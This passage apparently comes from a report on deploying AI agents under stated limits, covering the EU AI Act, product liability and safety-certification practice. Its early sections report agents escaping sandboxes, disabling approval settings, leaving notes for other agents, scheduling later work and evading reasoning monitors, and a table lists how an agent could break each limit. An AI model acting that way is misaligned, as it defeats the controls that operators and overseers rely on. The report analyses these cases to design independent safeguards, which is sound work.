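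None of these rates is an estimate for an agent that pays invoices. The testers had turned off safeguards and assigned the agents to attack something, and Astra's targets were simulated. ExploitGym was also unusually likely to provoke cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy.

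Safeguards seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated the test with the scaffold and standing instructions from its own products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

But an integrator that builds its own agent often replaces the provider's scaffold and instructions. The hundredfold reduction therefore also depends on a deployment condition, and OpenAI's result doesn't show how much of it would remain in a customer's scaffold.

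Agents have also behaved this way outside cyber tasks. OpenAI traced the earliest episode to 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files it couldn't open. It tried to break into the shared service to reach the internet, and failed. Four days later, another agent left the first message because it needed a missing scientific data file. These episodes show that an agent can behave this way just to finish a routine task, and agents in ordinary offices often meet broken links and missing files. Both agents were still in training, so the episodes don't show how often a released model would react this way.

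### Conditions that need independent evidence

If the agent could make a condition of the safety claim false, that condition needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving well. This applies to most of the limits an integrator would set.

| Condition | How an agent might break it | Evidence that doesn't rely on its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | It gets past the block or changes the network settings | Attacks on the block by testers at least as capable as the agent; settings that only an outside account can change |
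| Limited credentials | It finds or creates a login | Records from the system that issues and accepts logins |
| Approval for each action | It turns the approval setting off | A hold placed by the bank or mail server, beyond the agent's reach |
| No memory or contact between agents | It leaves notes in a shared service | A test in which one agent's machine leaves a marker and another's tries to read it |
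| Limited run length | It schedules work for later | A timer outside the scaffold that stops the machine and cancels its logins |

The scenarios in the third and fifth rows are plausible. In the simulation that Socket describes, one of Astra's flagged cases was an agent that enabled every available action, disabled approval for each one, and scheduled an automation.

A few conditions need less of this evidence. If a customer database isn't connected to any machine the agent can reach, the agent can't read it, no matter how the agent behaves. Withholding a login is weaker protection than it looks, because OpenAI's agents found working logins on the public internet.

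The evidence also goes out of date. OpenAI now argues that a company can't establish a security guarantee once and rely on it, because production systems change quickly and people introduce gaps by accident. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, likewise want developers to test the model and keep checking that the controls still work. They also hold that developers must disclose when outsiders can't verify a control.

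Monitoring can supply some of the evidence if it is fast enough. OpenAI's responders must now pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The invoice agent described earlier could finish a whole run in that time. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning is only partly independent of the model. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade such monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when researchers had told them to.

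For some limits, no independent evidence is possible. An agent that needs the open internet can reach systems it has no permission to attack, so "it attacks only the listed systems" describes only the agent's conduct. The provider should move that limit from the assumption to the guarantee, then report how often the agent broke it in tests with the network open.

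## Do stated limits narrow a provider's duties under the EU AI Act?

Stated limits narrow some of a provider's duties under the EU AI Act of 2024. Their largest effect is on whether an agent counts as high-risk, because that depends on the purpose the provider states for it. The provider of a high-risk agent must also address uses that the provider has ruled out but could reasonably expect.

### Who is the provider of an agent?

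The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Nannini and colleagues explain that both sets apply when an agent is built on another company's model. The model provider has duties under Chapter V. The agent is an AI system, and if it is high-risk, its provider has a much longer list of duties under Chapter III.

The Act uses "provider" for both the company that develops an AI model and the company that builds a system on it. A system provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. When a retailer builds a refund agent on a Claude model, Anthropic is the model provider and the retailer is the system provider. The retailer is also a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. An integrator that buys a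 finished agent and only adjusts its settings is usually just a deployer.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that an agent isn't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs a third-party safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and credit.

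Article 53 requires model providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A provider could include its deployment conditions in this information, though the Act doesn't require anything as specific as a maximum run length.

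### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider sets it through its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A deployment condition in those documents therefore becomes part of the intended purpose. If the provider of a CV-screening agent writes that a recruiter must read every CV the agent rejects, using the agent without that review is outside the intended purpose.

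Such use may still be reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3(13) defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". If busy recruiters predictably stop reading the rejected CVs, the provider has to plan for that, whatever its instructions require.

Write *I* for the set of intended uses and *F* for the set of uses that a provider can reasonably foresee. The provider of a high-risk system must consider the risks in

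*I* ∪ *F*

If the provider narrows its stated purpose, *I* shrinks, but the combined set loses only the excluded uses that people are unlikely to attempt.

A limit that software enforces can shrink both sets. If the screening agent can't send a rejection until a recruiter has opened the CV, rejecting a candidate without opening their CV becomes much less foreseeable, but opening it without reading it remains foreseeable.

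Three of the duties for high-risk systems use both concepts. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks and inform deployers. Stating a limit in the manual is therefore a poor substitute for a safeguard the provider could have built in.

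Article 13 of the AI Act covers the instructions for use. Recital 65, which explains the risk-management rules, calls for them to include foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks. The instruction "A recruiter must read every rejected CV" would be incomplete on its own, because the deployer also needs to know what could happen if nobody reads them.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. The oversight measures must aim to reduce risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and suit the system's autonomy and context. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so the provider of a high-risk agent would struggle to argue that careless approval is unforeseeable.

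Recital 65 limits these duties. It confines foreseeable misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour" given the system's characteristics and use. Providers need not train the system further to address such misuse, though the recital encourages them to consider doing so.

The duties also don't apply to systems outside the high-risk category. An email agent that can read all of a company's email and write to anyone may not be high-risk, and if it isn't, Article 9 doesn't require its provider to plan for predictable misuse. A credible limit on an agent's purpose can therefore remove these duties, even if the agent keeps a great deal of authority.

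### When does excluding a use count?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a provider to avoid the high-risk category by forbidding every high-risk use in its terms of service. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which would make the system high-risk.

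The Commission would look at the provider's contracts, usage policy and advertising as well as its instructions. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For example, a vendor could not rely on a ban on using its agent for recruitment if its sales video shows the agent sorting job applications.

The draft applies this rule particularly where a system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but under the draft, whether a use is foreseeable helps determine whether it falls within that purpose. Providers of more capable agents therefore have to state more carefully which uses are not intended.

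Before the draft appeared, providers could plausibly argue the opposite. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, who thought providers could distinguish designing a system for a high-risk use from merely not preventing that use. The article also noted that regulators might disagree.

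The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks it may set a high bar. It notes that many providers explicitly mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. Smith (2026), one of Nannini's co-authors, similarly argues in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the text overturns assumptions some people had about general-purpose assistants.

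According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft also requires linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, to be assessed as a whole. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid high-risk status by having one agent extract facts from CVs and another rank the applicants. Only genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work, and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose, could fall outside the high-risk category.

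The guidelines are not final. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, and in mid-November Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still pay attention to it.

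### When an integrator becomes the provider

An integrator that builds its own agent is the system provider from the start. For a company that buys a finished agent, Article 25 decides whether it takes over the provider's duties. This happens if the company

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

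Giving an agent more authority doesn't always meet one of these tests. If a company buys an invoice agent and turns off approval for new payees, the agent becomes more dangerous. But paying suppliers is not a high-risk use in Annex III, with or without approval, so Article 25 doesn't make the company the provider of a high-risk system.

Extra authority is more likely to matter when the agent is already high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Letting a CV-screening agent send rejections by itself could qualify. The line between an agent's expected adaptation and a substantial modification is harder to draw, and Nannini and colleagues identify it as a particular problem for agents. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

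The original provider can reduce its remaining duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Under Article 25(2), as adopted in 2024, it stops being the provider of that particular system but must normally cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and technical access that the new provider reasonably needs. It doesn't owe this help if it specified that limit, so an integrator that ignored the limit loses a source of information.

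In an example from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft forbids customers from using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a customer does so anyway. The customer could then become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers knowing. Breaching such a provider's duties can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb".

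Under the Commission's draft, the outcome of such a case could change if Microsoft's other material had promoted the assistant for recruitment. The assistant would then already have been high-risk when it was sold, and Microsoft would be its provider. The customer would be a deployer, with fewer duties. A vendor could therefore lose the protection it sought from an exclusion if its other material contradicts that exclusion.

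Model providers can have duties too. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research organisation CERRE, explains that under Article 25(4), third parties that supply systems, tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access they will supply. An integrator could use this agreement to ask which tools and run lengths the model provider tested. CERRE warns that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act.

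### Models with systemic risk

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have further obligations because these models could cause large-scale harm. A model enters this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it, or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and tool use, which are among the criteria in Annex XIII, can be decisive for designation.

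A usage policy that forbids unattended agents wouldn't change how much computation was used to train the model, and probably wouldn't change how autonomously it can work. A provider therefore can't expect to leave the category by stating narrower limits.

Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do this. As Faroldi notes in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (2026), the Code lists the ability to operate autonomously and plan far ahead among the sources of risk. It also lists conditions of deployment, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems.

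The Code requires signatories to test a model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use. They must account for any integrations they are planning or considering for the model. They must also account for integrations they know others use with similar models, unless they can rule out similar use of their own model.

A provider could exclude such a use by running the scaffold itself and offering no command line. If it instead sells the model through an open interface and knows that customers connect similar models to command lines, it could hardly exclude the use with a sentence in its terms. Under the Code, limits that the provider can enforce therefore carry more weight than limits it only writes down.

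The Commission has begun to ask how providers apply these rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safeguards.

### Can a provider foresee how an agent will be misused?

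The philosopher Faroldi argues that providers of general agents cannot do the risk assessment the Act requires, because it depends on a stable purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and known probabilities and severities of harm. "Helping users" is too broad a purpose to identify risks from, while a narrower one would misdescribe the agent. A manufacturer can list the few ways a coffee machine might be misused, but a coding agent can combine actions in ways its developer never imagined, and may discover new ones itself.

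Faroldi thinks more testing or better data won't solve this. He makes the same objection to the rules on systemic risk, because they still rely on providers to foresee harmful effects. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs can also miss a plan made up of harmless-looking steps.

The Commission thinks the Act's existing rules apply to agents because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. This doesn't answer Faroldi's objection that providers can't comply with those rules. The Commission also describes its views on regulating agents as "only preliminary".

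A better reply to Faroldi is that the Act requires reasonable foresight, not a list of every possible sequence of actions. A provider has to recognise that an agent may try to get past a network block, but it doesn't have to predict which commands the agent will use. Such attempts are much easier to foresee after the incidents at OpenAI in 2026. The provider can then plan for outcomes, such as data leaving the company or money going to a stranger.

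The drawback of this reply is that a provider has no duty under Article 9 to prevent a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The more open-ended an agent is, the more of its possible harms may be unforeseeable and so outside that duty.

Faroldi accepts that ordinary risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to a sandbox. He suggests measuring risk for a particular agent in a particular environment. One option is to set constraints, such as "use only permitted actions", and add up the probabilities that the agent breaks them, weighted by how serious each violation is. In its simplest form, this is

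*R* = Σ *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the agent breaks constraint *i* during a run, and *wᵢ* is the seriousness of doing so. Suppose an agent breaks a spending limit in 1% of runs and sends data to an outsider in 0.1%, and its provider considers the leak 20 times as serious. The spending limit then contributes 0.01 to *R*, and the leak 0.02. Testers can estimate these probabilities only if they know what the agent can reach. Deployment conditions supply that information, so they could make the Act's risk assessment workable for a narrow agent.

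For general agents, Faroldi proposes rules addressed to the agent itself. Developers would design the agent to treat legal norms as reasons for acting. The proposal depends on developers being able to build such agents and to tell whether an agent accepts a rule or merely complies with it, which Faroldi says observation can't reliably show.

Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the existing framework. They think it already addresses the risks of agents in principle, and they derive what agents would need in practice from the Act's requirements. For cybersecurity, for example, they conclude, as OWASP does, that something outside the model should enforce an agent's permissions. But they found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools.

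Gardhouse and colleagues find larger gaps in the Act. They argue that it pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, although the Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. They also consider the Act's oversight rules a poor fit for systems meant to work with little human involvement. Agents also widen the differences in what model providers, system providers and deployers know, for example about which tools an integrator has added.

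Existing concepts therefore seem adequate for an agent with a narrow purpose and limits that other software enforces. They give much less guidance for an agent that its provider sells for almost any computer task.

### When the rules apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

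| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers; a duty to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

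Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The new dates apply even if the remaining standards are not ready.

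### The invoice agent reads job applications

Suppose the company with the invoice agent also receives CVs in a folder, and asks the agent to read them and rank the candidates. Paying suppliers was not a high-risk use, but recruitment is, under point 4(a) of Annex III. The Act's consequences for the company depend on how it acquired the agent.

| How the company got the agent | Who would be the high-risk provider | What the other party would owe |
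|---|---|---|
| Built it on another company's model | The company | The model provider owes documentation and a written agreement on information and access |
| Bought an agent that its vendor sells only for invoices | The company, because it changed the purpose | The vendor owes cooperation, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use |
| Bought an agent that its vendor advertises for any office document, including job applications, but whose terms forbid recruitment | Probably the vendor, under the Commission's draft | The vendor owes the full set of high-risk duties |

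The agent doesn't need its bank login to rank candidates, so the company could remove that access. The provider would then have more duties than before, even though the agent would have less authority. The payment limit and the approved list of payees would not protect an applicant whom the agent ranks unfairly.

Keeping a recruiter in charge of the final choice wouldn't necessarily take the agent out of the high-risk category. According to Legal 500, classification under the draft guidelines depends on how much the agent influences the decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise reports that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the result. The Act exempts some systems that only do minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and ranking candidates on their personal qualities would normally count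 as profiling.

The provider would also have to plan for foreseeable misuse of the ranking. A recruiter might invite the top ten candidates and never look at the rest, a risk the provider could reduce by showing recruiters a sample of low-ranked applications. A manager might reuse the agent to choose employees for promotion. The provider would have to warn deployers about both risks.

Legal 500 explains that if the company puts the screening agent into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the company significantly changes the agent's design after that date. Replacing the model or adding a tool that sends rejections might be such a change. The EU's data protection law would still apply to the company, and it already restricts decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing.

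## Who is liable when an integrator exceeds the stated limits?

Both the integrator and the provider can be liable, meaning a court can order them to compensate people the agent harms. The integrator is usually easier to blame because it exceeded the limit. But a provider can't always defend itself by pointing to the limits it stated, especially if it could have foreseen the breach and prevented it at a reasonable cost. Liability also depends on the kind of harm, because product-liability law protects injured people far better than businesses that lose money.

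### Why a warning isn't always enough

Product-liability law makes the maker of a defective product compensate the people it injures, even if they never bought anything from the maker. In the US this is mostly state law, but many judges follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, guidance that the American Law Institute published in 1998. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, courts that follow the Restatement judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

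The Restatement's commentary adds that a maker who can reasonably design a risk out of a product shouldn't rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. A factory press with a "keep hands clear" sticker can still be defective if a cheap guard would have kept hands out. For an agent that pays invoices, an instruction to get approval for each payment is like the sticker, and a hold at the bank is like the guard. But the alternative has to be reasonable, and a provider that only sells access to a model can't install a hold at its customer's bank.

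US courts haven't settled whether an AI system is a product. If it isn't, the victim usually has to prove negligence. This generally means showing that the company had a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, expects this to be difficult because a victim would first have to establish what reasonable care means for a frontier model, while the developer holds the relevant evidence. Even a careful employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work, but Weil notes that this rule doesn't cover AI agents.

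Since January 2026, California law has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, points out that this doesn't settle who is responsible when several companies' systems interact. A provider can still argue that the integrator was at fault.

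### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Victims have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless.

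Under the European Union's Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, but also reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of other products that people are likely to connect to it. Under Recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a machine operator's lapse of concentration counts as foreseeable. An employee who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it seems to be in a similar position. The Directive's test isn't limited to high-risk systems, unlike the AI Act's duty to plan for foreseeable misuse.

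The model inside an agent is probably a "component", because the Directive's definition includes intangible items. If a defective component makes the agent defective, the victim can claim full compensation from either the integrator or the provider. The provider can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that the integrator also contributed to the accident.

The provider has one defence that resembles a conditional safety claim. Under Article 11(1)(f), the maker of a component isn't liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design. A provider could argue that the model is sound and that an agent that pays without approval is badly designed. The victim could reply that the model itself was defective because it followed an instruction hidden in an invoice.

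A provider that can still update its software can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was a missing safety update within its control. So a provider that learns its customers routinely remove an approval step may have to respond.

Under the Directive, a court must also presume that the product was defective if a victim presents a plausible claim and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. The same presumption applies if an agent lacks the logging that EU or national law requires. The company can try to disprove the presumption in either case.

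Despite all this, the Directive would have covered little of the harm in the incidents described earlier. It compensates only natural persons, not companies, and only for the following:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Hugging Face is a company, and the database that Replit's agent deleted held business records. An attack on someone's reputation, like the article about Scott Shambaugh, isn't on the list. Summer Yue's deleted emails might qualify if they were purely personal, but a court could reduce her compensation because of her own mistakes.

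### Driver assistance outside its stated conditions

The closest tested precedent involves Autosteer, the steering part of Tesla's Autopilot system. Tesla told owners in the manual to use it only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software still let them turn it on elsewhere.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had been standing beside the SUV, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

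US safety agencies have treated this kind of misuse as foreseeable. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicles, found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes.

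In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have had three features, all of which have rough equivalents for agents:

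| Missing feature | What it would have done | Rough equivalent for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing | Blocked Autopilot on that road | Software that refuses payments outside the stated limits |
| Camera-based driver monitoring | Checked that McGee was watching the road | Planted bad payments that test whether the approver is reading |
| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | Stopped the car when McGee didn't | A second model that blocks dangerous actions |

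The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the maker built the product. The Chamber adds that more automatic braking could cause rear-end collisions, and that drivers don't need a warning that distraction is dangerous. It also points out that the driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

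The last argument is the most relevant to integrators. An integrator that rewrites a scaffold to remove an approval step has overridden a safeguard, much as McGee did, but one that keeps the provider's default settings and stops paying attention has not.

The victims reply that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A provider that advertises unattended overnight work while its terms require supervision could face a similar argument.

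Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In November Tesla was still asking the appeals court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the court upholds liability, they want the punitive damages cut to at most three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or roughly $130 million.

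The victims were bystanders, which may have mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver was a plaintiff and had been drinking. Two trials with such different facts can't establish a rule, but a jury would probably sympathize more with a stranger harmed by an agent than with an integrator who ignored the limits.

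Under the EU Directive, if a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the bystanders full compensation, with no reduction for McGee's fault. On the Florida jury's figures, that would be $129 million instead of $43 million. Tesla could then try to recover McGee's share from him under national law. The Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

### Terms of use as a defence

AI companies have also tried to use their own terms of use as a defense. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old boy blame ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI argued in a November 2025 filing that he had misused the product, citing terms that forbid minors to use it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safety measures.

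In another case, a suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the harm or known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In a third suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models doesn't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit. Their allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court.

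If courts accept that argument, it could also affect agents. A provider that blocks some actions in software but forbids unapproved payments only in its terms would have to explain why it didn't block those payments too. A good answer might be that it doesn't run the customer's payment system.

All three cases concern a chatbot, which can cause harm only if a person acts on what it writes. An agent can send a payment itself, which makes it harder for the provider to argue that a person's decision caused the loss. An agent may also harm someone who never saw or agreed to the terms.

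### How contracts divide the loss

A contract between provider and integrator can determine which of them ultimately bears a loss. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A contract may also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to reimburse the other. US courts rejected disclaimers of liability for physical goods decades ago, according to Hyperdimensional, but such disclaimers still largely protect software companies from their customers' claims.

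These terms don't bind an injured person who never agreed to them. Article 15 of the European Union's Directive also prevents any contract from limiting what a company owes an injured person under the Directive.

Suppose an agent injures someone, and a court orders the provider and the integrator to pay €100,000 between them. The victim may collect all of it from the provider, which then claims it back from the integrator under an indemnity. If the integrator has only €30,000 left, the provider bears the other €70,000. An indemnity is therefore worth little to a provider whose customers are small and uninsured.

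If an integrator has waived the right to recover its losses from a small software company that supplied a defective component, the Directive upholds that waiver. This could help a start-up that sells one tool for agents, but not the largest model providers.

A provider can also have direct obligations to people outside the contract. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued Workday, which supplies screening software to employers. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* reports that the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a law under which both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

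### Worked case: a supplier loses money

Suppose a model provider requires a person to approve every payment. A company builds an invoice agent on the model, then removes the approval step because it slows the work. A fraudster sends invoices in a real supplier's name with a new account number, and the agent pays €48,000 into that account. The supplier has delivered its goods but has not been paid.

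The supplier's best claim is against the company and doesn't depend on product-liability law. Paying a fraudster doesn't normally settle a debt to someone else, so the company still owes the €48,000. The company would also struggle to argue that the agent acted without authority. According to Mondaq, a company can give an agent authority through settings and permission toggles, or implicitly, by repeatedly letting the agent do a certain kind of task.

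If the company goes bankrupt, the supplier may seek compensation from the provider. The supplier can't recover its loss under the Directive, because recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, even for a self-employed supplier. US product-liability law generally excludes it too. The supplier would then have to sue for negligence, but courts are often reluctant to make a company compensate strangers for purely financial loss. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

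If a court did consider a negligence claim, two facts about the provider would matter:

| Did the provider know that customers often remove approval? | Did it offer a setting for this? | Likely effect on the supplier's claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Weakest. The company broke a clear rule by changing its own software. |
| Yes | No | Stronger. The provider foresaw the breach, but the supplier must still show that it could reasonably have prevented it. |
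| No | Yes | Stronger. The provider built the means to break its own rule, so it could hardly call the breach unforeseeable. |
| Yes | Yes | Strongest. The provider knew about the practice and could have removed or restricted the setting. |

Even in the last row, the supplier could lose because its loss is purely financial.

These facts would matter more if the agent injured someone. Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to control the hot water in a block of flats, and the provider requires an engineer to approve any change to the boiler. The landlord removes that approval step, the agent raises the temperature, and a tenant is badly scalded. The Directive covers this injury. The provider could blame the design of the landlord's agent, but that defence would be harder to prove if the design used a setting the provider had supplied.

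Changing a setting could also affect liability if the landlord had bought a finished agent. Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service takes on the maker's liability. Where product-safety law sets no other threshold, a change to a product's performance, purpose or type is substantial only if the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee it and it alters or increases the hazard. A vendor that offers an "approval off" switch should have foreseen that customers would use it, so the landlord might not take on the vendor's liability by doing so.

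Providing a connection for other tools is less risky for the vendor. Recital 18 says that a maker doesn't consent to an outside component merely by making the connection technically possible.

A provider would gain little protection under the Directive by not finding out what its customers do, because the test is what use was reasonably foreseeable, whether or not the provider had looked. Anthropic has also published figures on how often people skip approval, so its competitors would struggle to claim that this was unforeseeable.

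## How can a conditional claim be written so that it holds in use?

A conditional claim is most likely to hold in use if the integrator must check its conditions before relying on it, and software keeps checking them while the agent runs. Car and railway engineers have long required the check before integration, because suppliers often finish a part before anyone knows what it will go into. Software that checks an agent during a run is newer, and most of the evidence for it comes from simulations.

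### Certifying a part before the whole exists

A chip maker may finish a microcontroller before any carmaker has chosen it for a steering system. Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, call such a part a "safety element out of context". The process is roughly as follows:

1. The supplier imagines a use, such as power steering, and writes down the safety requirements a carmaker would probably set for the chip.
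2. It writes down what the chip needs from its surroundings. For example, a separate circuit must cut power to the steering motor if the chip stops responding.
3. It designs and tests the chip against the assumed requirements, then gives the carmaker the assumptions along with the evidence.
4. The carmaker compares each assumption with the actual vehicle.
5. If an assumption doesn't match, the carmaker can show that the difference is harmless, change the vehicle's design, or ask the supplier to change the chip and analyse the effects.

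A carmaker whose design lacks the separate circuit has to resolve the mismatch before it can cite the supplier's evidence. Model providers publish some material that resembles steps 1 to 3, but an integrator usually has no duty to carry out step 4 unless the use is regulated.

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling systems, has a rule for conditions that pass through several companies. A supplier lists "safety-related application conditions" for its product. For example, the supplier of a device that detects trains by counting axles might require staff to confirm that the track is empty before they reset the counter. The safety case for the whole installation must either show that the installation meets each condition or pass the condition on to whoever can meet it, such as the railway's operator.

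The same rule would suit agents that reach customers through a vendor. If a model provider requires a person to approve payments to new accounts, the vendor of an invoice agent would have to either build in a hold on those payments or pass the condition on to its customers in writing.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

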